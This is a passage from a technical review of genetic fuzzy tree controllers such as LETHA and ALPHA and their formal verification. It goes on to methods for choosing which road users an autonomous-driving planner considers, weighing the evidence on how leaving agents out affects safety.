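The output is the weighted average, 60 per cent. Arnett, Cook and colleagues use the same arithmetic in a controller that balances a pendulum (*Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*). Other fuzzy systems combine the rules differently. The output changes smoothly with the inputs, and an engineer can read every rule.

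A complete system needs a rule for every combination of sets, so n inputs with m sets each require mⁿ rules. With three sets per input, two inputs need 9 rules, five need 243, and 150 need about 4 × 10⁷¹. Kelly Cohen, one of Ernest's supervisors, told Reilly that four or five inputs are easy to handle, but that no computer could handle a hundred unless the designer broke the problem into a cascade of smaller decisions. So many rules are hard to evaluate, and someone or something also has to find the right conclusion for each one.

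### Splitting the decision and training the parts together

*Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced the method with a program called LETHA. LETHA defends a squadron of four simulated aircraft against incoming missiles, using lasers that recharge and a limited stock of interceptor missiles. It divides this task among eight small rule systems. One sets the level of caution, another selects the laser or an interceptor, and a third controls when the laser fires. Others take over when the enemy jams communications.

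A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, finds the rules. It encodes each rule's conclusion as a digit, so a table of nine rules might become the string 012123133. The algorithm starts with random strings, builds a controller from each, runs it through simulated missions and scores it. It then makes new strings by recombining sections of the better-performing ones and changing some digits at random. Each small rule system has its own section of the string, but the score depends on how the whole controller performs. The rule systems can therefore adapt to one another during training, although none of them receives all the inputs.

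LETHA's string has 448 digits, whereas Ernest and colleagues calculate that a single rule system for the same problem would need about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ digits. They trained LETHA in about 30 hours on one laptop, then ran it 100 times on each of twelve new missions, where it succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of runs. These rates are high partly because the researchers had set each mission's supply of interceptors to meet a required success rate of at least 90 per cent.

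Ernest and colleagues assigned the inputs by judgement. The rules that time the laser use the squadron's total weapons but not those of the individual aircraft that will fire. They call the individual aircraft's state "weakly independent" of this decision, and judge that the extra computation would far outweigh its minor relevance. Adding two inputs with four sets each would add computation by raising the number of laser rules from 192 to 3,072, but they report no comparison of performance with and without the inputs.

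In another case, the designers found that they had left out something important, because an earlier version of LETHA kept conserving its weapons when it had no reason to. Even when it was about to leave the combat zone with a full stock of interceptors and one threat remaining, it could still send only one countermeasure against each incoming missile. Each countermeasure had a 90 per cent chance of success. Against six missiles, with no time for a second attempt, the chance that at least one would get through was 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. Two countermeasures per missile would have reduced it to about 6 per cent. Ernest and colleagues wrote that the squadron was "foolishly dying", so they added a rule system that uses the remaining mission time and the number of known threats to decide how many countermeasures to send.

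The designers overlooked a relevant input, the time left in the mission. The omission became obvious because it caused losses in ordinary simulated missions, but training might never reveal a missing input that matters only rarely.

Ernest and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfectly trained tree can never outperform an equally well-trained single rule system that connects every input to every output, and that it can lose accuracy if the designer has not accounted for coupling. They argue for the tree on the grounds that nobody can train the single system.

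### What ALPHA's defensiveness branch keeps and loses

ALPHA applies the method to a harder problem. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness. The defensiveness branch rates, from 0 to 100 per cent, how far each aircraft should be on the defensive against each threat. It has two layers:

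1. The first layer takes the horizontal distance to the threat, the threat's altitude and the friendly aircraft's own altitude, and reduces them to one number, the effective range.
2. The second layer combines the effective range with the threat's azimuth (its horizontal direction) and its turn rate, both relative to the friendly aircraft.

The paper does not give the number of fuzzy sets in this branch. If each input had three, a single system with all five inputs would need 3⁵ = 243 rules, while the two layers, with three inputs each, would need 3³ + 3³ = 54. With five sets per input, the single system would need 3,125 rules and the two layers would need 250.

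The effective range is a sensible summary because a missile generally flies farther in thin air, but it discards the altitudes. Suppose the first layer gives the same effective range to two threats, one 30 kilometres away with both aircraft flying low and the other 50 kilometres away with both flying high. Suppose also that the friendly aircraft turns less sharply in thin air, so it should start evading earlier if the threat turns towards it. The ideal ratings might be as follows.

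| Situation | Threat turning away | Threat turning towards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km away, both low | 20% | 60% |
| 50 km away, both high | 20% | 90% |

If the azimuth and turn rate are the same, the second layer receives identical numbers for both situations and must rate them the same. Training that weighted the two equally might settle on 75 per cent for a threat turning towards the aircraft. If the aircraft started evading at a rating of 80 per cent, it would not evade when it should while flying high.

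The first layer could compensate by giving the high-altitude threat a shorter effective range. The second layer would then treat it exactly like some closer threat at low altitude, which might be wrong in other ways. The condition for safely merging states applies to this branch of the controller, so the split loses nothing only if all combinations of distance and altitude with the same effective range need the same rating at every azimuth and turn rate.

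Other parts of the tree can use altitude, but for some decisions no other branch can correct the defensiveness rating. In Ernest and Cohen's design, the defensiveness measure alone determines which aircraft should evade a missile whose target is unknown and when to fire missiles defensively. The training score also subtracts the defensiveness of ALPHA's aircraft throughout each mission. If the score uses the same measure, any situation that the measure underrates would also be penalized too little in training, and the search would be less likely to favor trees that avoid it.

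Ernest and Cohen admit that splitting the problem carries "a risk of not accommodating for all sources of coupling", but say that "through optimal design this can be minimized if not entirely mitigated". One of their example missions partly supports this claim. An ALPHA aircraft fires a missile that will probably miss, to force the enemy to turn away. A second ALPHA aircraft then fires from the other side, even though its launch computer shows that the enemy could easily escape. The computer does not account for the first missile, which has cut off the best escape route. The value of the second shot depends on the first, and the designers had built the tree so that it could use this coupling.

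But the designers had to know about the coupling to build it in, and an experienced fighter instructor helped them. The example is not evidence about couplings that neither they nor the instructor thought of. "Optimal design" is a result designers hope for, and the paper gives no procedure for checking whether they have achieved it.

### The trials and the speed of the decisions

In the mission that Ernest and Cohen analyse, ALPHA controls four red aircraft against two blue ones. All six have the same flight performance, but the blue side has longer-range missiles and support from a radar plane, while the red side has to rely on its own sensors. ALPHA uses more than 150 inputs, including positions, speeds, estimated missile ranges and the number of shots the enemy has fired. The simulator adds noise and possible sensor failures to the data.

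The main human opponent was Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and combat instructor. Lee could easily defeat the program the Air Force Research Laboratory had used before. He fought the mature version of ALPHA repeatedly, never scored a kill and was shot down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen. According to Reilly, ALPHA also beat other experts, even when its aircraft were deliberately handicapped in speed, turning ability, missiles and sensors.

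This is good evidence that a tree of small rule systems can fight well in a simulator, but weaker evidence about how often the tree fails. Ernest and Cohen do not report how many times Lee flew, and they defer formal results to later publications. Lee was a co-author and had helped to develop ALPHA's tactics. ALPHA also had twice as many aircraft, although this was meant to offset its weaker missiles and radar. An interface the designers built for human opponents gave a player only "modest, but reasonable" control over two aircraft, so human losses in matches that used it may partly reflect the controls.

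The trials also did not vary the filter. A test of the defensiveness branch would compare the two-layer version with one that also passed the altitudes to the second layer, using the same opponents and training time. Without that comparison, ALPHA's victories show only that any missed couplings did not cause it to lose those fights.

On a single 3.2 GHz processor core, ALPHA averaged 154 decisions a second for all four aircraft, or one every 6.5 milliseconds. Ernest and Cohen also give a rate of 1,100 decisions a second, which excludes the time needed to receive and interpret the data. The rules and related calculations therefore took about 0.9 milliseconds of the 6.5, and handling data took most of the rest. Reilly reports a time of less than a millisecond, which agrees with the higher rate.

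These figures suggest that decision speed was not the main reason to split the rules so finely. If richer rules had taken ten times as long, the whole cycle would still have lasted only about 15 milliseconds. Fighters approaching each other at 1,500 miles per hour close by about 4 metres in 6.5 milliseconds, 10 metres in 15 milliseconds, and 100 to 200 metres in the 0.15 to 0.30 seconds that Ernest and Cohen give as a human's visual reaction time. So ALPHA would have kept nearly all its advantage over a pilot. The larger benefit was in training, because the genetic search had to run thousands of simulated fights and find a conclusion for every rule. Reilly reports that the designers did this on a $500 consumer computer.

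### A comparison of split and unsplit rules

A later experiment compared systems with different amounts of splitting. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) trained fuzzy trees for a small battle in the computer game StarCraft 2. Six infantry soldiers, a medical aircraft and a tank had to defeat 16 fast-moving aliens. The tank was difficult to control because its shells also damage friendly units near the target.

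In the original tree, three small rule systems controlled the tank's fire. One rated how much damage a shot would do to the enemy, another rated how safe it was for friendly units, and the third combined the two ratings. With five sets per input, each system needed 25 rules, for a total of 75. A second version put all four inputs into one system with 5⁴ = 625 rules. A third put every decision for every unit into a single system, which would have needed 39 million rules, too many for the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips therefore reduced the number of sets and trained a version with 4.2 million rules.

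All three trained for 50 generations, with 60 candidate controllers in each. The version with 4.2 million rules performed much worse than the original tree, although with the same sets and perfect training it could have done at least as well. This agrees with the previous section's statistical argument that a system with fewer inputs can do better when it has little experience to learn from. However, the version with 625 rules finished slightly ahead of the one with 75, after trailing for most of the training.

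The result supports splitting a decision when the alternative is millions of rules, but not when the decision has four inputs, where the larger system was still easy to train. The small difference between the 75-rule and 625-rule versions could be due to chance, because the search is random and each version was trained only once. Defensiveness in ALPHA has five inputs, so a designer could probably test an unsplit version of that branch as well.

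### Proving properties of the rules

Because the rules are explicit, engineers can translate them into logic and prove that a controller has a certain property without relying on a sample of test cases. Ernest and Cohen describe this method for ALPHA. They convert the fuzzy rules into first-order logic, which can express claims about all values of a variable, and pass them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The engineer states a property, and the solver searches for input values that violate it. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds for all initial conditions. Any violating values it finds are a counterexample that the engineer can use to correct the rules.

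The threat-rating controller from earlier in this section shows why this is possible. For distances d between 0 and 20 kilometres and closing speeds s between 300 and 600 metres per second, its four rules reduce to one formula:

threat = 60 − 2d + s/15

An engineer might require a rating of at least 70 per cent for any missile within 5 kilometres that closes at 300 to 600 metres per second. Under the formula, the rating falls with distance and rises with speed, so its lowest value in this range is at d = 5 and s = 300, where it equals 60 − 10 + 20 = 70. This proves that the requirement is met for every combination of distance and speed in the range, whereas a simulation could check only some of them.

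Arnett and colleagues did this for the pendulum controller. It has two inputs, the error in the pendulum's angle and the rate at which that error changes, with seven sets each, giving 49 rules. Between neighbouring peaks the output is a polynomial, and the full controller has 36 such pieces. They used the solver to prove that the controller always gives negative feedback, meaning that when the error and its rate have the same sign, the motor pushes against them. They also tried to prove stability by Lyapunov's standard method, which uses an energy-like function to show that a system stays near its target. That result was inconclusive, which does not imply that the controller is unstable.

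The angle and its rate of change fully describe the motion of this simple pendulum, so the designers omitted no state variables. Even so, proving properties of the controller and pendulum's combined behavior was harder than proving properties of the controller's immediate output.

Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, applied the method to a simulated drone that collects targets inside a corridor with fixed boundaries. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a feature produced with the research team, lists the four requirements. The controller must not order a manoeuvre beyond the drone's capabilities when it flies at its minimum or maximum speed. The drone must not turn when the space ahead is too short for a turn. If a side sensor measures less than 50 metres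 to the corridor wall, the drone must turn away from the wall. If it is flying straight along the middle of a straight corridor, it must continue. The analysis was useful because it showed which requirements the trained controller met and which it violated. The controller violated several, and the team left the corrections to future work.

For the StarCraft experiment, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips wrote four safety requirements and used a solver to check them after 9,000 training battles. The controller violated three. For example, the medical aircraft was supposed to give healthy soldiers who were not under attack a priority below 0.25, but the solver found a case where it gave 0.3. The cause was one rule whose conclusion was "low" instead of "very low". In another case, the tank gave a priority of 0.55, above its firing threshold of 0.50, to a shot that would have hurt a wounded friendly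 soldier. After manual corrections, the solver proved that the controller met each requirement for all input values.

High training scores had therefore not ensured safe behaviour, even in a small system of 150 rules. ALPHA may likewise behave unsafely despite its record against pilots. A Research Outreach feature quotes the team mentioning formal verification of "certain safety-critical aspects" in connection with ALPHA, but does not identify those aspects.

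One of the four proofs concerned the strictest requirement, which prohibited any shot that would damage a friendly unit. A corrected controller met it in every case but lost its test battle, because the tank held its fire while the enemy surrounded and killed the soldiers. The requirement did not cover harm from failing to shoot.

### Inputs outside the proof

These proofs cover every value of the inputs that the rules use. In the notation of logic, if x stands for those inputs and f(x) for the controller's output, a typical proof establishes that

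for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

where P is a condition on the inputs and Q is the required output. Safety may also depend on something else, z, that the controller does not receive. The requirement is then that f(x) is safe for all x and all z. If the safe action for some x depends on z, and no single action is safe in every case, no controller that uses only x can meet this requirement, however good its rules are. The first statement can still be true and the solver can still prove it.

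Suppose an aircraft turns left whenever its threat rating exceeds 50 per cent, and the rating depends only on a missile's distance and closing speed. An engineer could prove that the aircraft always turns left when a fast missile is near. The proof would be correct even if the turn caused a collision with a friendly aircraft on the left.

The StarCraft tank's rules use a number, calculated by other code, for the damage a shot would do to friendly units. If that code left out a soldier, the number would be zero and the rules could allow the shot. The proof that the tank never fires when the number is above zero would still hold. The drone's five distance sensors point forwards and sideways, so a proof that it turns away from a wall within 50 metres would not cover another drone descending from above.

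Ernest, Arnett and Phillips say they verified only the fuzzy tree, not the game's behaviour. They propose adding models of movement, damage and reloading so that a solver could check, for example, whether the controller can lose any friendly units. Engineers could then include more variables in their requirements, but they would still have to think of those variables first. Ernest and Cohen suggest a related analysis that measures how strongly each input, or combination of inputs, affects ALPHA's output. This could reveal that an input has too little influence, but it cannot measure the importance of an input the tree lacks.

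Formal methods can find some of the losses caused by splitting. In ALPHA's defensiveness branch, the altitudes enter the first layer, so an engineer could write a requirement about them and have the solver check both layers together. If the requirement set a minimum rating of 85 per cent for a high-flying aircraft with a threat turning towards it, the solver would find the case where the tree gives only 75. The engineer would have to suspect the problem before writing the requirement, but wouldn't have to guess the exact combination of distance, altitude and turn rate that causes it.

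For inputs that never reach the tree, designers need other evidence, such as simulations with varied surroundings or a runtime monitor that uses different sensor data.

### The approach since ALPHA

By 2022 Ernest and Timothy Arnett, who led much of the verification work, were at Thales Avionics, part of the aerospace and defence company Thales, which sells a software package for building genetic fuzzy trees. Three Thales employees wrote the StarCraft paper. In the 2022 Research Outreach feature, the team said ALPHA had defeated twelve pilots, but again did not give the number of fights or the conditions.

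Later published work concentrates on explanation and proof, in smaller problems than ALPHA's. By 2026, researchers at the University of Cincinnati were combining fuzzy rules with a conventional optimisation program to plan a drone's take-off. They based the rules on US and European aviation regulations and validated their approach only theoretically, using a low-fidelity aircraft model.

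## Simulation and log replay: planners that consider only some agents

The designers of a genetic fuzzy tree choose its inputs once, before the first flight, but a driving planner must choose which agents to consider in every cycle because the road users around a car change from second to second. Researchers have tested methods for choosing these agents mostly in simulation and by log replay. Most tests measure how well a method ranks agents or how much it changes a prediction, and very few measure whether the car hits anything.

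### How Waymo's ranking works

Refaat and colleagues used the planner, rather than human labellers, to generate examples of important and unimportant agents for training their ranking system. They ran the planner in simulation on recorded drives, with no deadline, so they could use the slow, accurate models for every agent. The planner treats each agent as a constraint and adjusts its plan step by step until it satisfies all the constraints. The researchers recorded how much each agent's constraint changed the plan, then used fixed thresholds to sort the agents into "most relevant", "relevant" and "less relevant". They trained the system on about 54 million planning cycles and tested it on 11 million from other drives.

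The system consists of a neural network followed by two decision trees. The network receives ten top-down images of the 80-metre square around the car. They show the lanes, as well as the headings, speeds and accelerations of the car and the other agents. In two of the images, each pixel holds the time at which a vehicle was at that spot or should arrive there, so a few still images can replace a video. The network produces a map of importance scores. The decision trees, each up to 14 levels deep, then combine an agent's score from the network with hand-designed measurements, such as its distance, its type and the time it needs to reach the car's path.

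Training compares agents in pairs. If agent i is more relevant than agent j and their scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, the penalty is

log(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

which is small when i scores well above j. Comparing pairs turned out to matter more than adding the neural network. Trees that used only the hand-designed measurements and classified each agent separately put a most relevant agent first 35.6 per cent of the time. Training the same trees on pairs raised this to 78.0 per cent, and adding the network raised it to 86.9 per cent. A simple rule that mainly favours the agents due to cross the car's path soonest managed 21.9 per cent.

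The trees rank thousands of agents in about half a millisecond. The network takes about 10 milliseconds, so it runs in parallel and the trees use its output from the previous cycle. Using this older output barely lowers the average quality of the ranking. But an agent that the sensors have only just detected was not in the previous cycle's images, so the trees presumably have to rank it from the hand-designed measurements alone. The same applies to any agent more than 40 metres ahead, which is outside the square area the network covers. If the car and an oncoming vehicle are both travelling at 20 metres per second, they cover those 40 metres in one second.

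The labels record what the planner did, which may differ from what it should have done. Suppose a flaw makes the planner ignore a cyclist approaching from behind during a right turn. The cyclist's constraint never changes the plan, so the method labels the cyclist less relevant. A ranking model that learned these labels perfectly would get a perfect test score and give the cyclist a less accurate forecast every time. Running the accurate models on every agent prevents labelling errors caused by poor forecasts, but not those caused by the planner.

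Coupling between agents can also distort the labels. If two pedestrians are side by side and one has already made the planner stop the car, the other does not change the plan, so the method may label that pedestrian less relevant. For planners that do not attribute their changes to particular agents, Refaat and colleagues suggest planning once with an empty road and once with a single agent on it, then comparing the two plans. This would rate both pedestrians as important. However, it would miss a car in the next lane that matters only because a parked van forces a lane change, since that car would not affect the plan on an otherwise empty road.

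### What a good ranking score can hide

To judge a whole ranking, Refaat and colleagues use a score from web search called normalised discounted cumulative gain. The agent in position k has a grade r(k) of 2 if it is most relevant, 1 if relevant and 0 if less relevant. For the top K positions, the unnormalised score is

DCG = r(1) + Σ r(k)/log₂ k, summed from k = 2 to K

Dividing this by the score of a perfect ranking gives a value between 0 and 1.

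Suppose a scene has three most relevant agents. A perfect ranking scores 2 + 2 + 2/log₂ 3 = 5.26. If the system ranks two of them first and second but puts the third, a cyclist, in tenth place behind seven agents that do not matter, it scores 2 + 2 + 2/log₂ 10 = 4.60, or about 0.87 of the perfect score. If the cyclist dropped out of the top ten, the system would still get 0.76 of the perfect score.

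The effect on safety depends on where the system sets its cutoff. If it has time to run the accurate models on only five agents, the cyclist gets a rough forecast. A hard filter that kept the top five would delete the cyclist, and the ranking would still score 0.87 for the top ten. The system averaged 0.92 on the test set. It would have the same average if it ranked 36 per cent of cycles perfectly and made exactly this ranking mistake in the other 64 per cent. The average cannot rule this out, though nothing suggests that it happened.

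The 86.9 per cent figure has a similar gap, because a ranking counts as a success if any one of the three most relevant agents comes first, even if the other two come last. A safety case would need to include how often any of the three falls below the cut-off, and for how many cycles in a row, but Refaat and colleagues report neither. Their system does rank the agents again before every planning cycle, so some mistakes may last only a fraction of a second.

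### Honda's risk threshold

The Honda filter replaces learned importance with a formula. In most of the risk models that Puphal and colleagues compare, the risk from an agent is

R = ε/(ε + d)

where ε is a constant and d is a distance between the agent and the ego vehicle. The risk is 1 when d is zero and approaches zero as d grows. The models differ in which distance they use. The simplest takes the current distance. The path distance is the smallest gap between the two vehicles' future paths on the map, and the closest encounter is the smallest gap if both keep their present speeds. The researchers' own proposal, the trajectory distance, compares only the stretches of path that the two would cover in the next T seconds:

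d = min ‖p₂(m₂) − p₁(m₁)‖, for 0 ≤ m₁ ≤ v₁T and 0 ≤ m₂ ≤ v₂T

Here p₁(m₁) is the point m₁ metres along the ego vehicle's path, v₁ is the vehicle's speed, and p₂, m₂ and v₂ are the corresponding quantities for the other agent. In the tests, T was 12 seconds.

For example, a car and a cyclist are each 30 metres from the point where their paths cross at a right angle. The car travels at 10 metres per second and the cyclist at 5. With ε set to 1 metre, the models give these results.

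| Model | Distance d | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance | 42.4 m | 0.02 |
| Closest encounter | 13.4 m | 0.07 |
| Path distance | 0 m | 1 |
| Trajectory distance | 0 m | 1 |

The closest encounter gives a low risk because, at constant speed, the car passes the crossing point three seconds before the cyclist. But if the car slowed to 5 metres per second for its turn, the two would arrive together. The trajectory distance ignores timing, so the filter keeps the cyclist. This measure is weak for agents that are standing still. For a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, v₂T is zero, so the formula uses only the pedestrian's present position, and whether the filter keeps them depends on the threshold.

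The more complex models allow for uncertainty. One represents each agent's future position as a bell-shaped probability distribution and measures how much it overlaps with the ego vehicle's. Another, survival analysis, adds up these overlaps over time.

Puphal and colleagues tested the models on about 500 synthetic variants of one intersection, with 30 to 100 agents in each. Because nobody knows which agents matter, they used survival analysis as the baseline and measured how well the other models agreed with it. A true positive rate of one means a filter kept every agent that survival analysis kept. If survival analysis underrates some kind of agent, a filter with the same fault would get a perfect score. The overlap model came closest to the baseline, which is unsurprising because survival analysis is built from the same overlaps.

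They recommend a threshold so cautious that the filter misses few or none of the agents in the baseline set. In their example, the filter reduces 32 agents to 24. This saves a quarter of the time if the planner's work is proportional to the number of agents, and 58 per cent if the work grows with the cube of that number. For a planner that considers three options for every agent, removing eight agents divides the number of joint futures by 3⁸ = 6,561.

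The method assumes that the sensors have detected every agent and that the system knows each agent's future path, from a map or some other source. It could therefore underestimate the risk of hitting a pedestrian who crosses where the map shows no crossing. Puphal and colleagues define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, but their filter calculates only the probability because, they argue, the planner can add severity later. The planner can do this only for the agents that the filter keeps. If a pedestrian and a parked van have the same probability of a collision, the filter removes both or neither, although hitting the pedestrian would be far worse.

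Nor did they connect the filter to a planner. They left to future work the question of whether filtering raises accident rates.

### Selecting agents by interaction

A filter can also choose agents by how strongly they and the ego vehicle affect each other. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network on recordings equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. It predicts a vehicle's path both with and without knowing what another vehicle is about to do. If the car behind will probably brake when the ego vehicle brakes, the two predictions differ. The interactivity score averages this difference over the possible paths of one vehicle:

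I(A, B) = Σ p(s_A) × D[p(s_B | s_A) ‖ p(s_B)]

where s_A and s_B are possible future paths of vehicles A and B, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The score is zero if knowing what one vehicle will do does not help to predict the other.

The researchers tested the score by having the network predict the ego vehicle's own path, as a stand-in for planning. Scenes typically contained 10 to 32 cars. In one experiment, they deleted all but the highest-scoring agents. This gave better predictions than keeping the nearest agents when they kept up to four, but worse predictions when they kept more.

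In a second experiment, the low-scoring agents stayed in the scene as context, but the network no longer predicted their paths. It predicted the ego vehicle's path more accurately than when it predicted every agent's, as long as it still predicted at least the three most interactive agents. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that the shorter list helped the network focus on the agents that matter. The network could still use every agent's position and movement, so the gain came from prioritisation and is not evidence for a hard filter.

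The score has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It can be high for two cars that slow down side by side at a traffic light, because each car's braking helps to predict the other's even though neither causes the other. It can also be close to zero for an obstacle. A truck broken down in the autonomous car's lane will stay there whatever the car does, so the prediction for the truck is the same with or without the car's plan. A hard filter based on this score alone could delete the truck, whereas a rule that kept the nearest agents would retain it as the car approached. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest combining the score with distance.

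### Why deleting irrelevant agents changes predictions

In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people label each recorded scene in part of a Waymo dataset, marking every agent that influenced the self-driving car. The researchers counted an agent as causal if at least one person marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of agents were causal. The researchers then deleted different groups of agents and had several prediction networks forecast the car's path again. They measured error as the average distance between the car's real path and the closest of six predicted paths.

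| Agents deleted | Average change in error per scene |
|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal agents as there were causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary agents | 0.089 m |

Deleting the agents that should not matter changed the error by 25 to 38 per cent, depending on the network. The error changed little in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight. Deleting causal agents had almost three times the effect of deleting the same number of non-causal agents, so the networks responded more to the agents that people considered important.

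Deleting all the non-causal agents improved the predictions of a network called MultiPath++ in 43 per cent of scenes. These improvements partly offset the larger errors in other scenes, so the average error rose only 5 per cent, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, although the error in a typical scene changed by much more. The average alone would therefore make the deletion look nearly harmless.

These findings are compatible with those of Tolstaya and colleagues because an agent can be irrelevant to the driver and still useful to the network. For example, a row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is. Roelofs and colleagues found cases in which the network predicted a path that broke the road rules after such agents were removed, even though it had a detailed map. Tolstaya and colleagues got their improvement without removing these agents.

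Another reason is that the networks were trained on full scenes. A scene without 87 per cent of its agents may be unlike anything in the training data, and the networks became less reliable as more agents were removed. When Roelofs and colleagues trained a version of MultiPath++ on scenes with some stationary agents randomly removed, the average change per scene fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the error on complete scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. A designer who puts a hard filter in front of a prediction network should therefore train the network on filtered scenes.

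Some of the deleted agents may also have mattered. If the car was behind a queue of five vehicles, labellers were told to mark only the one directly ahead. Deleting the other four removes the evidence that the marked vehicle is about to brake. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) notes more generally that people labelled the agents individually but the test removes them in groups, which can expose joint effects that no single deletion would show.

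Even so, the human labels have an advantage over Waymo's automatic ones because they do not depend on the planner's reactions. Roelofs and colleagues propose using them to check automatic measures of relevance. If the planner ignored a cyclist whom the labellers had marked, comparing the two sets of labels would reveal the error.

### Attention is an unreliable filter

A transformer already computes attention weights, which determine how much information flows from each input to each output. These weights resemble relevance scores, so a filter could use them with almost no extra computation. *PlanT* (2022) describes a transformer planner that works from a list of objects instead of images, which made it 5.3 times faster than equivalent pixel-based planners. The results indicated that its attention could identify the most relevant object even when that object was far away.

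Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, point out that the evidence for this was indirect. The earlier test gave a rule-based driver only the object with the highest attention and checked how well it avoided collisions. They instead tested attention against the planner's own behaviour, using a newer version, PlanT 2.0, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object in turn, ran the planner again and calculated

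R = max(Δv/2.0, Δp/1.5)

where Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second and Δp is the average shift in the planned path in metres. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1.

None of the three ways of combining attention weights identified every relevant object, and a setting that found more of them also included many irrelevant ones. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction but did worse on multi-lane roads and at intersections, which are often crowded and where a filter could therefore help a planner most.

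Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose the values 2.0 and 1.5 in the formula because merely listing the same objects in a different order changes the planner's output, and in one case in a hundred the change exceeds these values. Their test therefore has to ignore some real effects. If removing a pedestrian makes the car plan to drive 1.9 metres per second (about 7 km/h) faster and leaves its path unchanged, the test treats the pedestrian as irrelevant.

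### Restoring dropped objects when a plan fails

An imperfect filter might be acceptable if the planner could detect and correct bad omissions. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this in robot and puzzle-like planning problems. A neural network gives every object a score between 0 and 1. The planner first tries to solve the problem with only the objects that score at least 0.9, plus any that the goal mentions. If it finds no plan, or if the plan does not work in the full problem, it lowers the threshold to 0.9², then 0.9³, and so on until a plan works or every object is included.

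In one example, a robot has to put block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. Planning fails when the problem includes only B and D. The next threshold adds A to the problem, so the robot can move A off B first.

The training labels avoid one problem with coupling. To label a practice problem, the method removes objects one at a time, putting each one back if the planner can no longer solve the problem. If either of two keys would open a door, it can remove one but not both. The network still scores each object individually, however, so if a recipe needs three identical eggs, it has to give every egg in the kitchen the same score.

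Filtering can save a lot of planning time. In a simulation with a robot arm and about 1,000 cans on a table, planning with every object did not finish within two minutes in any test. With the filter, the planner took about two seconds and always succeeded.

Whether this would help a car depends on what triggers the restoration. Dropping a cyclist makes the driving problem easier, so the planner will almost always find a plan, and only checking that plan against the full problem can reveal the mistake. Silver and colleagues make the same distinction between leaving out a necessary key, which makes planning fail, and leaving out an obstacle, which makes the resulting plan fail the check.

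A car could run this kind of check by comparing its finished plan with every agent that the filter dropped. Comparing one plan with fifty agents takes little time, since the slow part is searching through many possible plans. But the robot's check works because the rules of its world are known. The car has to guess where the cyclist is going, so it needs at least a rough forecast for every dropped agent. If the check finds a conflict, the car also needs time to plan again, or a safe manoeuvre such as braking if there isn't time. The check can't protect against an agent that the sensors never detected.

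One of the test problems shows how a plan can pass a check and still be unsafe. A driver travels between cities, may get a flat tyre at any step, and can change it only in cities that have a spare. The planner assumes one outcome for each action and plans again if something else happens. If it assumes that the tyre holds, a route without any spares passes the check, even when the filter has dropped every city that has one. The method failed on 8 per cent of these problems, compared with 1 per cent when the planner used all the objects, but the results varied so much between training runs that chance could explain the difference. In autonomous driving, a check has the same weakness if it tests a plan only against each agent's most likely movement.

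### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan and must then plan from the situation that results. To measure how a filter affects safety, a study would run the same planner through the same traffic with and without the filter and count the collisions. Work from 2025 and 2026 has come close, but none of the studies below made this comparison.

The closest work is *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, by Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025). Their planner treats traffic as a game in which every agent chooses its path in response to the others, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of players. An earlier paper, *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning* (2023), proposed choosing players by their influence instead of keeping a fixed number of neighbours. Qiu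 and colleagues trained a network to select players based on the agents' past movements.

In the simulations that followed, simple agents moved towards their goals, and one of them replanned at every step. With ten agents in the scene, the network kept an average of 2.75 players, including the planning agent. If computing time grows with the cube of the number of players, the smaller game takes about a fiftieth of the time. The planning agent's closest distance to another agent averaged 0.504 metres, compared with 0.568 metres when it considered everyone. A rule based only on distance gave 0.477 metres. With four agents, selection also reduced this average, from 0.850 to 0.797 metres.

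Selection therefore seems to reduce clearance somewhat, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero. The study does not report whether any collisions occurred, and an average gap of half a metre could include a few runs in which the agents touched.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports collisions that the researchers traced to a missing input. In one scenario in the driving simulator CARLA, oncoming vehicles drift into the car's lane on a rural road with fences along its right side. The planner had learned to imitate a rule-based driver that took the fences into account, but its own input did not include them, and it repeatedly hit them when it moved over to make room. The researchers explain that such details are difficult to add because every extra object increases the transformer's computation. They did not test a version with the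 fences included, so we don't know how many collisions this would have prevented.

The same planner shows how a benchmark can determine what counts as relevant. The original PlanT received no information about pedestrians, because cars drove so slowly in the older CARLA tests that pedestrians made no difference. The new version includes pedestrians, but only while they are moving. Gerstenecker and colleagues added this condition because the simulator's pedestrians wait for the car to come closer before they cross, and the car would otherwise stop for them, leaving both waiting. On a real street, the same rule would hide from the planner a pedestrian who was standing still but about to step off the kerb.

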